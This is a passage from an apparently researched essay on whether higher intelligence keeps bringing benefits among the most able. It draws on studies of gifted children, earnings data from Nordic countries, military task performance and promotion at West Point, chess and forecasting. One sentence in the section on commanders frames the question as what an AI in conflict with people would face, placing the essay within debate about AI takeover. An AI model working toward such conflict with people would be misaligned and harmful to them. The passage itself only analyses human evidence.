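More recent studies are larger. Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, found the effect in 7,127 American students but little sign of it in 1,506 German ones. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), an analysis of the German Wechsler norms, found it at all ages and most strongly in young adults. A preprint, *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, gives the most precise estimate, using the original data of 42,207 children and adolescents from 20 German test standardisations. The average change in the g loading was −0.046 (95 percent confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

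Bardach and colleagues analysed the scores of 17,979 American children who were tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade in a study funded by the US Department of Education. Of their 34 estimates of b, 26 were negative, two were positive and six were indistinguishable from zero. They also checked whether skill specific to one subject matters more for abler children, as it should if g becomes less important and narrower abilities become more important. It mattered less in 23 of 34 estimates.

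Bardach and colleagues preferred the explanation that a strong specific skill can make up for low general ability. Another explanation is that the scale squeezes high scores together, as happens when a test has too few hard questions. A squeezed scale would make both g and specific skill appear to add less at the top, and the size of one effect would determine the size of the other. If squeezing explains the b of −0.120 for fifth-grade maths, it should also produce an effect of −0.108 on the value of specific skill. The estimate was −0.112, which is close enough to suggest squeezing. But squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because in the working-memory test specific skill mattered slightly more for able fifth-graders while g mattered less.

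### Children who are better at maths than at words

None of these studies covers the far upper tail of ability. To study people that able, psychologists use talent searches, which give the SAT, an American college admission test, to children of about 12. The test is far too hard for most children of that age, so scores vary even among exceptional ones. According to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), the sum of the maths and verbal scores is an excellent measure of general intelligence among above-average students. Psychologists call the gap between the two scores tilt.

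*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people to age 38. Before they turned 13, all had scored in the top one in 10,000 on at least one of the two parts. Those who had excelled in maths tended to work in computing and engineering, and those who had excelled verbally leaned towards the social sciences, according to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank.

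Some tilt is inevitable in a group chosen this way, even if Spearman's law is false. With a correlation of 0.5, a child at the one-in-10,000 cutoff on maths, +3.7 SD, has a predicted verbal score of only about +1.9 SD. The children's weaker scores were higher than this predicts. For 94 percent of them, even the lower of the two scores was in the top 1 percent. Under a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, only about a third would have managed this, and 94 percent would require a correlation above 0.8. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, because talent searches usually invite children who have already done well on a school test. Still, these figures show little sign of a group of mathematical prodigies who are ordinary at everything else.

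Their careers separated much more than their abilities did. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) concluded that even profoundly gifted people "primarily do what they are best at", and that the pattern of their abilities guides the direction they take. A girl in the top one in 10,000 at maths and the top 1 percent verbally could become an excellent lawyer. If she becomes an engineer instead, she won't appear on a list of leading lawyers, and someone who compares only such lists will think her abilities are more lopsided than they are. The smaller differences in ability still matter for predicting careers. Lubinski and Kell (2018) report that long-term forecasts are more accurate when they use several abilities together, measured finely enough to distinguish people within the top 1 percent.

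### Why abilities might come apart

Spearman thought of g as energy that drives many engines, one for each mental ability. Doubling an engine's fuel doesn't double its speed, so people who already have a lot of g should gain less from having more.

Later theories propose a bottleneck instead of a fuel. Deary and colleagues describe two, by Anderson and by Detterman. Each holds that many tasks depend on some shared process, such as the speed of basic mental processing. If that process is slow, it lowers a person's scores on all of those tasks. If it is fast, other things limit performance, and they differ from task to task. This would explain why the correlations in the table fall steeply at the low end of ability and then level out, because once the shared process is no longer the limit, making it faster should not weaken the correlations further.

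An alternative explanation compares intelligence to money. Poor families spend nearly all their income on food and housing, while richer families differ more in what they buy. Similarly, able people may have more freedom to put their effort into whatever interests them, and years of specialised practice then widen the gaps between their abilities. Tilt and career choice fit this account well.

If investment were the main cause, abilities should separate as children grow older, while a bottleneck should matter at any age. Deary and colleagues found differences by ability but almost none by age, which favours the bottleneck, although their pupils spanned only a few years of adolescence. Bardach and colleagues found signs of both. Between kindergarten entry and fourth grade, the influence of specifically mathematical ability on maths scores rose from about zero to 0.41, while the influence of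 g hardly changed (0.88 to 0.84). Schooling and practice do seem to create specialised skill, but in children generally, not only in the most able.

### How large is the separation?

A bend as strong as the German estimate would reduce the kind of overlap shown in the earlier table. Suppose two tests each have a g loading of 0.7, so that they correlate at about 0.5, and that g and all other influences on scores follow bell curves. With no bend, about 12 percent of the people in the top 1 percent on one test are also in the top 1 percent on the other. If b is −0.046 for both tests, as in the German estimate, the overlap falls to between 7 and 8 percent. If the bend is about twice as strong, at −0.1, the overlap falls to about 4 percent, which is still four times the level expected by chance. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape in the far upper tail, where nobody has checked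 it.

Ordinary imperfect correlation would keep about 88 of every 100 people at the top of one ranking out of the top of the other, and Spearman's law adds only four or five. The first premise of the sceptical argument is therefore true as a statement about rankings. The stronger reading, that general ability fades away among the most able, has little support. Correlations stay positive in every band Detterman and Daniel measured and stop falling above IQ 108, and nearly all the one-in-10,000 children were outstanding at their weaker subject too.

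## Do higher scores keep paying off above the top one percent?

Even if the same people came top in every mental test, their highest scores might bring them no further benefit. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams describes a widespread belief that the benefits of IQ level off, usually at about 120, and that people above this threshold achieve no more than people who just reach it. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. It is the most extreme version of the claim that benefits flatten, because it gives no value to further ability.

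Testing the threshold hypothesis requires comparing people who are all above the supposed threshold. If those furthest above it achieve more than those just above it, the hypothesis is false. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the hypothesis appeals to people who have noticed that some very creative individuals don't score especially well. Others point to Terman's gifted children, whose high scores didn't guarantee eminence. Neither observation is evidence of a threshold, because higher scores can improve the odds of success at every level without guaranteeing it.

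*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) sets four conditions for fairly testing whether higher scores still bring benefits within the top 1 percent. The ability test must be hard enough to separate people within that group. The sample must be large. The outcomes must be varied and rare, because an achievement everyone can reach doesn't distinguish the very able from the merely able. And the study must follow people long enough for them to become experts at something. A study that doesn't meet these conditions may well find no benefit from higher scores even if there is one.

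### Following the top 1 percent to middle age

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Lubinski and Benbow themselves have led for decades, comes closest to meeting the conditions. It recruited children through talent searches that gave them the SAT at about 12. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) describes the first three cohorts, 1,569 boys and 840 girls, all in the top 1 percent for their age. Between 77 and 82 percent of each cohort answered a follow-up survey at about 33, and the researchers later searched patent databases, booksellers' listings and university websites.

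The main comparison divides the participants into quarters by their SAT scores. After ten years, Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters on 37 educational measures, and the top quarter was clearly ahead on more than 90 percent of them. Later results on careers show that 13.2 percent of the top quarter had secured a patent, compared with 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter and about 1 percent of Americans. In the top quarter, 10.5 percent had an income in the top 5 percent of the country, compared with 4.8 percent in the bottom quarter.

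Lubinski and Benbow write that even the bottom quarter did far better than the general public on such measures. For patents that is true. For income it isn't, since a random group of Americans would have about 5 percent of its members in the top 5 percent. (In fairness, the participants were in their mid-thirties, and many of the people they were competing with were further on in their careers.)

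Park shows the same gradient from the other end, by looking up the childhood scores of people who later reached different stages of a career in science, technology, engineering or maths:

| Later achievement | Average SAT maths score at about 12 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's as final degree | 575 |
| PhD | 642 |
| Tenure-track post outside the top 50 US universities | 659 |
| Tenure-track post at a top-50 university | 697 |

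The last row includes only 18 people, but the lowest scorer among them, with 580, outscored more than 60 percent of all participants.

The patent rate climbs faster within the top 1 percent than it does between the average person and the top 1 percent. Rare achievements tend to produce this pattern even when the return to ability is constant. Suppose that getting a patent takes a total in the top 1 percent on some mixture of ability, drive, training and luck, and that ability correlates with this total at 0.3. About one in 22 people at +2.4 SD, which is typical of someone just inside the top 1 percent for ability, would then get a patent, compared with about one in 11 at +3.5 SD. Under the threshold hypothesis, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent should have had the same rate.

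The researchers often add a weaker argument, which the evidence on careers doesn't depend on. They say the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, because IQs there start at about 137 and extend beyond 200. But nobody can measure IQs near 200, and a wide span of IQ points needn't be a wide span of ability.

### One in 10,000

The third cohort included the 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning. Kell and colleagues found that 142 of them, or 44 percent, held doctorates. The figure was about 23 percent for people in the top 1 percent and about 2 percent for the general population. Forty-nine of the 320 held a total of 133 patents.

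The comparison is similar for tenure. By about 38, 7.5 percent of the 320 had tenure at a research-intensive university. In two cohorts chosen at the ordinary top-1-percent level, 4.1 percent had it some four decades after their childhood test. The second figure comes from an abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science by someone who had joined the study at 11. The more selective group was well ahead despite having had fewer years to earn tenure.

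Still, most of the 320 had neither a patent nor a professorship. Among the 225 who reported an income at about age 33, the median was $80,000, and incomes ranged from $1,200 to $1.4 million. More ability improved the odds of many kinds of success, but a great deal still depended on other things.

A second sample makes a fluke less likely. It consists of 259 people whom Duke University's talent search identified at the same one-in-10,000 level. Lubinski and Benbow report that 37 percent of them earned doctorates and 9 percent secured patents, compared with 44 and 15 percent in the original group. More of the Duke group had at least one peer-reviewed article, 39 percent compared with 24 percent. These percentages have standard errors of 1 to 3 points, so some of the differences between the groups are probably noise.

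### Was it the ability or the help?

Julian Stanley, the psychologist who started the study, set out to nurture gifted children as well as study them, and enrichment programmes grew up alongside the research, according to Nature (2016). The writer Erik Hoel objects that this spoils the results. In a passage that a reader of Stewart-Williams quotes, he points out that 95 percent of the one-in-10,000 group had some form of accelerated schooling, so the study did not just observe what very able children do when left alone.

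The objection seriously weakens comparisons with the general public, because nobody can say how much of the gap between 44 percent and 2 percent comes from ability and how much from attention, ambitious parents and early entry to university. It weakens comparisons inside the study less, because the bottom quarter had also come through a talent search. The top quarter may have received more help or won places at better universities, but Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after adjusting for participants' level of education and the calibre of their universities. This is a demanding check, because ability might improve outcomes partly through better education.

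Many of the outcomes are also academic. Doctorates, articles and tenure reward skill at much the same kind of work as the SAT, and universities use test scores to decide whom to admit. A high score could therefore lead to these outcomes by helping someone get admitted, even if the ability behind it were useless afterwards. This is less of a concern for patents and incomes, and the best evidence on patents may come from Finland, where the army tests nearly every male conscript. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites work by Aghion and colleagues that matched those tests to patent filings. About 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual puzzle test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median, and the share never fell as scores rose. These men did not come from a talent search, and *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can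 Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the findings within the top 1 percent also hold up in randomly drawn samples of gifted people.

The evidence stops at about one in 10,000, which is IQ 156 on the usual scale. Even a test meant for 17-year-olds is too easy for some 12-year-olds at that level. Two participants in Park's sample got the maximum of 800 in maths, and the members of the one-in-10,000 group who later took degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740. The test can't be used to identify the ablest among people like these, and there are too few of them to compare in any detail. We therefore don't know whether greater ability still leads to better outcomes at one in a million.

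### Straight lines and curves

A threshold at IQ 120 is much easier to check, because about 9 percent of people score above it. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running surveys from the United States and Britain, with 48,558 participants in all. Unlike the talent searches, these surveys aimed to represent the whole population. Participants had taken an ability test when young, and the surveys tracked them afterwards. According to the catalogue of the National Longitudinal Surveys, which supplied two of the samples, the outcomes included education, income, health, body weight, depression and social life.

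Brown and his colleagues compared how well a straight line and a curve described the relationship between ability and each outcome. If ability stopped helping at some point, the relationship would level off there, and a curve should fit better. With a straight line, ability explained from 0.2 to 25.6 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome. A curve explained a further 0.1 percent on average. Nearly all the bends were too small to matter or did not reappear in another survey or a later round of the same one. The study found no threshold and no sign that high ability does harm.

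Brown and colleagues have good evidence against the popular threshold at IQ 120, at least for outcomes that depend strongly on ability, but the case against a threshold inside the top 1 percent rests mostly on the data on precocious children. Suppose ability explains about a quarter of the variation in an outcome, and all the benefit stops abruptly at IQ 120. A line with a bend at that point would explain roughly another 0.6 percent of the variation, which a survey of thousands of people could detect. If the benefit stopped at the top 1 percent instead, the bend would add only about 0.05 percent, because so few people are beyond it, and a study of the general population could easily miss that.

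Some outcomes have a curved relationship with ability, but none of the three financial outcomes in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* leveled off at the top. Debt was highest among people of average ability and lower at both ends. Savings rose more steeply at higher levels of ability, although this effect was no longer significant after adjusting for income. A straight line best fit the relationship between ability and financial stress.

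Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes online tests and decision-making tools, ran a smaller check on volunteers. *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports separate correlations for people with IQs below 92, between 92 and 108, and above 108. From the lowest group to the highest, IQ's correlations with personal income were −0.04, 0.005 and 0.084, and its correlations with school grades were −0.018, 0.121 and 0.202. Both sets of correlations rise with IQ, whereas a threshold would make them fall.

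People's ratings of themselves as employees were the exception, with a correlation of 0.458 in the lowest group and about 0.05 in the other two. Careless answers, which can raise correlations among low scorers, might explain part of that difference. The sample provides little evidence either way, because volunteers for an online test don't represent the general population, people reported their own incomes and grades, and most people in the "high" group, which starts at 108, are far below the top 1 percent.

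Erceg and colleagues also mention that thresholds do seem to exist for coming up with ideas. Jauk and colleagues (2013) asked people to do this and found that higher IQ made little difference to how many ideas they produced once IQ was above about 85, or to how original the ideas were once it was above about 100. They found no threshold for actual creative achievement.

### The Swedish plateau

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Sweden, which used to test young men for compulsory military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the scores of 59,000 men to their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed level at about IQ 115, one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than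 the men just below them. Ability showed a similar but weaker plateau in the most prestigious occupations.

Keuschnigg and colleagues asked whether very high pay reflects merit. They found no evidence that men with extraordinary wages were more deserving, on this measure, than men who earned half as much, according to a passage quoted in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. That conclusion follows from their data, if the data are right, but it doesn't follow that extra ability stops raising a person's wages.

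The Swedish study groups men by wage and compares their ability. To find out whether ability pays, we would have to group men by ability and compare their wages, and that graph can have a very different shape. For example, in an imaginary country, everyone earns €40,000, plus €10,000 for each SD of ability above the mean or minus €10,000 for each SD below it. One person in a hundred, picked at random, also gets a windfall of €100,000. The top 1 percent of earners are then the people with windfalls, and their mean ability is the same as the population's. The next 1 percent have high incomes because of ability alone, and they average nearly 2.7 SDs above the mean. A graph of ability by income would therefore rise and then drop sharply at the top, even though each extra SD of ability adds €10,000 to anyone's income, including that of the most able.

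Luck in real careers is less crude, and would more likely flatten the graph than make it collapse. Oikofuge describes two models by Denrell and Liu (2012) that the Swedish researchers built on. In one, simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as when a lucky first job leads to a better second one. Extremely skilled people still do very well, but they are rare, and their results were already so good that luck can't improve them much. Moderately skilled people are far more common, and the luckiest of them take many of the highest places. As a result, the most successful group is less skilled on average than the group just below it, as in Sweden.

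*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* summarises another analysis of Swedish enlistment data, by Lindqvist and colleagues, which grouped men by ability. Earnings rose most steeply with ability in the lowest-scoring group and about equally steeply in all the others. So in Sweden, where the plateau was found, the return to ability looks much the same across all but the lowest scores.

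### Finland and Norway find no plateau

The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Terviö repeated the Swedish paper's analysis in Finland, using 476,000 men born between 1962 and 1979 who had taken a similar army test, and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish graphs looked very similar for the bottom 90 percent of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve flattened while the Finnish one became steeper. In Finland, the share of men in the highest of the test's nine score bands kept rising from about the median of earnings, reaching 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners. In Sweden, the equivalent share was level above the 90th percentile of earnings and dropped sharply above the 97th.

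When Terviö instead sorted Finnish men by test score, their earnings rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile, and slightly faster above that. The true rise at the top may be steeper, because the records replace each wage in the top 1 percent with the median for that group.

Terviö then added Norway, with Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Steeper at the Top*. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar results for the two countries, with more than 350,000 men in each. The top 1 percent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1 percent. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

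Nobody has explained the difference convincingly. Sweden tested men before their service began, and so included 94 percent of those born there, while Finland tested only the 80 percent or so who served. Some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test. The two countries may also separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. In *IQ & Income*, persistentruminator suggests that a plateau early in men's careers might fade later, but this can't explain the difference between the Swedish and Finnish papers if the men in both were about the same age.

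The nine-band scale limits the results for both countries. If the bands follow their standard definition, the highest starts at 1.75 SDs above the mean, or about IQ 126, so men at 130 and 160 get the same score. This can make ability look flatter among top earners than it is. It probably didn't create the Swedish plateau, though, because Terviö got nearly the same Finnish curve with a much finer scale. The wage studies also cover only men, and, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out, the Swedish one looked only at cognitive skills. Terviö's Finnish data also included questionnaire scores for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and these too rose more steeply near the top of the earnings distribution.

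In all three countries, the best-paid 1 percent of men have an average IQ of roughly 115, far below the top 1 percent of ability. This matters more for the sceptical argument than the shape of the curve in the last few percentiles. Under a bell curve, a correlation of a little under 0.4 between ability and earnings would produce that average even if every extra point of ability were worth as much as the last.

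## Do high scorers make better commanders and strategists?

Sceptics who point out that the most intelligent people don't rule the world are usually thinking of generals and statesmen, not well-paid engineers. An AI in conflict with people would also face opponents trying to make it fail, as a general does, so success in command is a closer comparison than pay.

The claim that "intelligence doesn't win wars" could mean that high scorers do military tasks no better than other soldiers, that armies don't promote them, or that armies under intelligent commanders win no more often. Any one of these could be true without the others. Researchers have good evidence on task performance, some on promotion, and almost none on winning wars.

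### Tanks, radios and missiles

Enlisted recruits to the US armed forces take the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers verbal and mathematical skills. The services sort scores into categories. Category I is roughly the top 7 percent, categories I to IIIA together make up the top half, and category V is the bottom 9 percent, whom the law bars from enlisting.

RAND, an American research institute, reviewed studies that compared these scores with measured performance. In one, from 1986, Scribner and colleagues measured tank crews' performance by their firing scores on a standard training course. Replacing a category IV gunner with a category IIIA gunner improved performance by 34 percentage points, and the same change in the other crew position they examined improved it by about 20 points.

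Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, gave three-person teams a communications system to get working within a time limit. Some teams came from active signal battalions and others had just finished training. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, put operators of the Patriot anti-aircraft missile through simulated air battles. RAND's review gives the results that the statistical models in both studies predict for each category:

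| AFQT category | Active signal teams that succeed | Newly trained signal teams that succeed | Patriot operators' survival score (out of 100) | Hostile aircraft destroyed (out of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 89% | 76% | 68 | 53 |
| II | 80% | 60% | 58 | 51 |
| IIIA | 63% | 40% | 46 | 48 |
| IIIB | 47% | 25% | 37 | 45 |
| IV | 29% | 13% | 26 | 42 |

These are large effects. A newly trained team from category I is more likely to succeed than an active team from category IIIA. Among the Patriot operators, moving up one category helped at least as much as an extra year of experience. Higher scorers needed 20 missiles for ten correct kills, while category IV operators needed 24.

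A second exercise with the signal teams shows how easily a benefit can seem to level off. The newly trained teams had to find faults in the system. The predicted chance of finding at least one rises from 94 percent in category II to 97 percent in category I, so the extra ability seems to bring almost nothing. But the chance of finding four or more rises from 17 to 29 percent. The teams, the equipment and the gap in ability are the same in both comparisons. Nearly every able team can find one fault, which leaves little room for improvement on the easier goal. (The numbers come from fitted curves, which have to flatten as they approach 100 percent.)

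Adding a high scorer also helped teams that already had one. According to RAND, each additional high-scoring member raised a signal team's chance of success by about 8 percent.

Practice also improves performance. RAND reports that in air combat, a pilot's predicted chance of shooting down an opponent rises from 35 percent after 500 career flying hours to 49 percent after 4,000, while the predicted chance of being shot down falls from 14 percent to 3 percent. But test scores still seem to matter among experienced people. In a study of eight Air Force maintenance jobs, people with higher scores mostly did better on practical tests even after several years in the service.

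This evidence doesn't cover the extremes of ability, because AFQT scores are percentiles that stop at 99. A soldier with an IQ of 135 and one with an IQ of 160 get the same score. The studies also mostly describe the military of the 1980s, and they cover people who operate equipment, which is a different job from commanding a division, in exercises where nobody's life was at risk.

NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls the results for enlisted personnel "unambiguous" and the link for officers clear but less thoroughly studied. However, Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek write in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that fifty years of research on military personnel has taught us little about which personal attributes lead to superior performance. Both views may be right, because a timed exercise with a radio measures only a small part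 of what makes a good soldier, and an even smaller part of what makes a good officer.

### Who gets promoted

The sceptics' best military evidence is about promotion. *Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015) studied 13 years of graduates from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, using college admission tests such as the SAT to measure cognitive ability. Officers with higher scores had 29 percent lower odds of early promotion to major, 18 percent lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel and 32 percent lower odds of selection to command a battalion. The researchers had expected high scorers to do well.

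Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 percent of the lower-scoring officers were selected each time, these figures would mean that about 7, 8 and 7 percent of the higher-scoring officers were selected. The article compares officers "one standard deviation higher" with officers one standard deviation (SD) lower. If this means one SD above the average against one SD below it, the two groups are 2 SDs apart, and the odds fall by only about 16, 9 and 18 percent per SD.

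The comparison also held constant, among other things, sex, ethnicity, months deployed, branch of the Army, and the officers' academic and physical grades as cadets. Holding academic grades constant is a problem. Suppose grades reflect ability and effort equally, and promotion boards reward only effort. If two officers have the same grades but different test scores, the one with the higher score must have worked less hard, so the board will prefer the other. The analysis would then show a penalty for ability even though the board is indifferent to it. The penalty would appear even if ability helped an officer's career, as long as effort helped more.

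Spain and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They split officers into groups with low, medium and high military grades, which they used as a measure of motivation, and reported that the pattern held within each group. These grades come mainly from 11 ratings of how well a cadet did assigned jobs over four years. But motivation still varies a lot within each of these three broad groups, and a cadet who works hard at drill may not work hard at physics.

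Spain, Lin and Young (2020), in *Early predictors of successful military careers among West Point cadets*, followed 5,505 graduates who stayed in the Army long enough to be considered for early promotion to major. Military grades predicted early promotion and battalion command far better than either cognitive ability or academic grades did, and their advantage lasted over 16 years. This is less surprising than it looks, because both the grades and the promotions depend on superiors' opinions of how someone does a junior officer's job, and a cadet who impresses one set of officers will probably impress the next.

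Cognitive ability may also help officers by raising those same grades. Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, analysed data on 11,258 West Point cadets. Cognitive ability predicted both academic and military grades. Physical ability and grit, meaning perseverance towards long-term goals, were better predictors of who would complete the initial summer training and who would graduate. If ability raises military grades and military grades lead to promotion, comparing only officers with similar military grades misses one way ability helps.

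Duckworth and colleagues also found that cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit and lower physical ability. Beren's simulation of lazy geniuses would predict this, because West Point admits applicants on a composite of academic, athletic and other measures. The West Point result doesn't mean that grit usually matters more than ability. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that current evidence doesn't support that claim, although several studies find that adding grit improves predictions based on ability alone.

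Selection continues after admission, because officers can leave. Hosek and Mattock's *Learning About Quality*, which looked at the services' personnel more broadly, found that the services keep their better people, judged partly by speed of promotion, but tend to lose those with high AFQT scores. If the same is true of officers, some of the most able leave before any board considers them for command. Those who stay may be unusual in other ways, such as having fewer offers from civilian employers.

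RAND's *United States Service Academy Admissions* found that West Point applicants with higher composite scores were more likely to graduate and to reach lieutenant colonel, which points in a different direction from the 2015 odds. The composite combines academic aptitude with fitness and school record, so this doesn't show that aptitude itself helped. It does make it less likely that the Army systematically fails to retain or promote the people its academy tries hardest to recruit.

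If the penalty is real, its cause matters, and Spain and colleagues suggested four possibilities in their 2015 article. Able officers may spend more time at graduate school and so have fewer reports from field units to show the board. Senior officers may be biased against them, perhaps mistaking their questions for disloyalty. Able officers may notice that the Army doesn't value ideas and stop trying. Or they may really be worse at a junior officer's job, for example because their soldiers find it hard to identify with them.

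The article includes some evidence of bias against high scorers. A commander who selected soldiers for a special operations unit said his team avoided candidates with high IQ scores because "they take too long to make a decision". The boards didn't see test scores, so any bias must have worked through officers' records and evaluations.

Only the last of the four explanations supports the claim that intelligence makes someone a worse leader, and it concerns captains and majors. Spain and colleagues thought it "almost inconceivable" that ability wouldn't help generals with strategy, but they gave no data on generals. If bias is the explanation, brilliant generals are scarce because of what promotion boards like, and their scarcity isn't evidence of how brilliant people would command.

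Promotion still matters for the wider argument because it is one of the main ways people gain power, and it depends on other people's approval. Huntington-Klein and Rose (2017) studied what classmates and teachers had noticed about West Point cadets who graduated between 1980 and 1984. They recruited alumni from other years to read each cadet's yearbook entry, written by friends, and judge which traits it described. Cadets whom others saw as leaders, as determined or as sociable had more successful careers, military or civilian, 31 to 35 years later. Reputation may explain part of this, since people who look like leaders get more chances to lead.

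### Who wins battles

Almost no evidence connects a commander's intelligence with victory. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 to find out how superior numbers and other material and non-material factors affected the result. Its findings went against the emphasis on technology in recent writing. In 1980, the psychologist Dean Simonton published a similar study of land battles, comparing generals' characteristics, such as experience and past victories, with the circumstances in which they fought.

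Such studies can't measure the effect of intelligence, because intelligence tests didn't exist when most of these generals were alive. Historians can judge which side had the better commander, but they know who won. If winning makes a general look clever, their judgements will be correlated with the result even if cleverness had no effect on it.

Even with perfect data, the effect of a commander's ability would be hard to detect. The outcome of a battle depends on the difference in ability between the two commanders, which will usually be small if both armies choose their generals in similar ways. Other differences, such as one army being three times as large as the other, may also obscure the effect. So even if ability and victory were only weakly correlated, a commander far more able than any opponent could still have a very large advantage, though such mismatches have been rare in history.

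Catharine Cox used biographical evidence of what people could do when young to estimate the IQs of about 300 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850, for whom no test scores existed. She published the estimates in 1926 as part of Terman's research programme. Soldiers' estimated IQs were low compared with those of philosophers, scientists and writers, but still above the general population's. People who think that command requires little intelligence sometimes cite this ranking.

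The ranking is weak evidence because the method favours some careers over others. A future philosopher's early letters, translations and school essays closely resemble answers to an intelligence test, and his biographers are likely to preserve them. A future general may have shown his ability by organising other boys or reading terrain, which left no documents. When records were sparse, estimates tended to stay near the average, so a poorly documented childhood could look like a less intelligent one. The estimators also knew that their subjects had become famous.

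Even accurate estimates would not have shown whether intelligence helps a commander. Cox's soldiers were all successful enough to be remembered, and the list has no comparable group of failed generals to compare them with.

### Chess players and forecasters

Skill is easier to isolate in chess than in war, because players start with equal forces in almost equal positions, and ratings based on hundreds of games measure their strength accurately. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found an average correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill across earlier studies. Cognitive ability therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in skill, and most of the variation comes from other things, such as practice.

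The correlation was weaker among stronger players. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, it was about 0.32 among players without official ratings or rankings and about 0.14 among ranked players. It looks as if reasoning stops helping once a player is good enough.

Restriction of range could produce the same drop without any flattening. Suppose the correlation is 0.32 among all players and the ranked players are the best tenth. The variance of their chess skill is then about 0.17, compared with 1 among all players. The formula for a selected group gives a correlation of 0.14, which is what Burgoyne and colleagues found.

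The slope can settle the matter in groups selected for ability, but not among ranked players, because they qualify by their chess. Poor reasoners qualify only if they have some other unusual strength, such as longer practice, which good reasoners can do without. Among the best tenth of players, an extra SD of reasoning would go with only about 0.06 SD of extra chess skill, compared with 0.32 SD among all players, even though reasoning helps each player just as much. The same distortion affects any study that looks only at successful generals.

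This doesn't prove that the benefit of reasoning stays constant in chess. Burgoyne and colleagues also found a stronger correlation in children (about 0.32) than in adults (about 0.11), and strong players are more often adults. Reasoning may matter most to beginners, who have to work out each position, and less to experienced players, who recognise familiar patterns. In that case the benefit really would flatten, because knowledge would replace reasoning. The available correlations fit either explanation.

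Forecasting is closer to the work of political and military strategists. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a change of government or an outbreak of fighting. Their score depended on the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Someone who gave 80 percent to an event that occurred got a penalty of 0.04, and someone who gave 30 percent got 0.49.

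Volunteers who did better on intelligence tests made more accurate forecasts on average, but the relationship was modest. Political knowledge and open-mindedness also helped, and frequent updating predicted accuracy especially well. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters, about the top 2 percent each year, scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 80 percent of the population. Ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70 percent. On an IQ scale, those results would be roughly 113 and 108.

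Intelligence may matter even when the gap at the top of such a competition is only five IQ points. The top 2 percent of forecasters are about 2.4 SDs above the average forecaster in accuracy, so a correlation of only 0.14 between IQ and accuracy would be enough to put them five points ahead. As with Lewis's rich people, we can infer little from the small gap about how a much higher score would affect any one person's chances of reaching the top.

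Chess and forecasting each test only part of what strategy requires. Chess players can see the whole board, and forecasters don't have to outwit anyone or persuade an army to follow them. Still, test scores have some value in predicting performance in both, and neither provides good evidence that this value disappears among the most able.

"Intelligence doesn't win wars" could mean several things, but only the claim about promotion has much support, which comes from mid-career officers at one academy. Studies of military tasks contradict the idea that intelligence is useless to soldiers. Whether it brings victory can't be tested with the existing studies of battles. Nobody has measured how extreme scorers perform in high command, and there may never have been enough of them to study, as with national leaders.

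## Why are the leaders of companies and countries not the highest scorers?

Sweden has intelligence test records of a kind that doesn't exist for history's generals. Its army tested nearly every young man before anyone knew who would succeed, and researchers later matched the scores to the men who went on to run companies or sit in parliament. The records also cover men who never led anything, so researchers can compare them with the leaders.

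### What future leaders scored at 18

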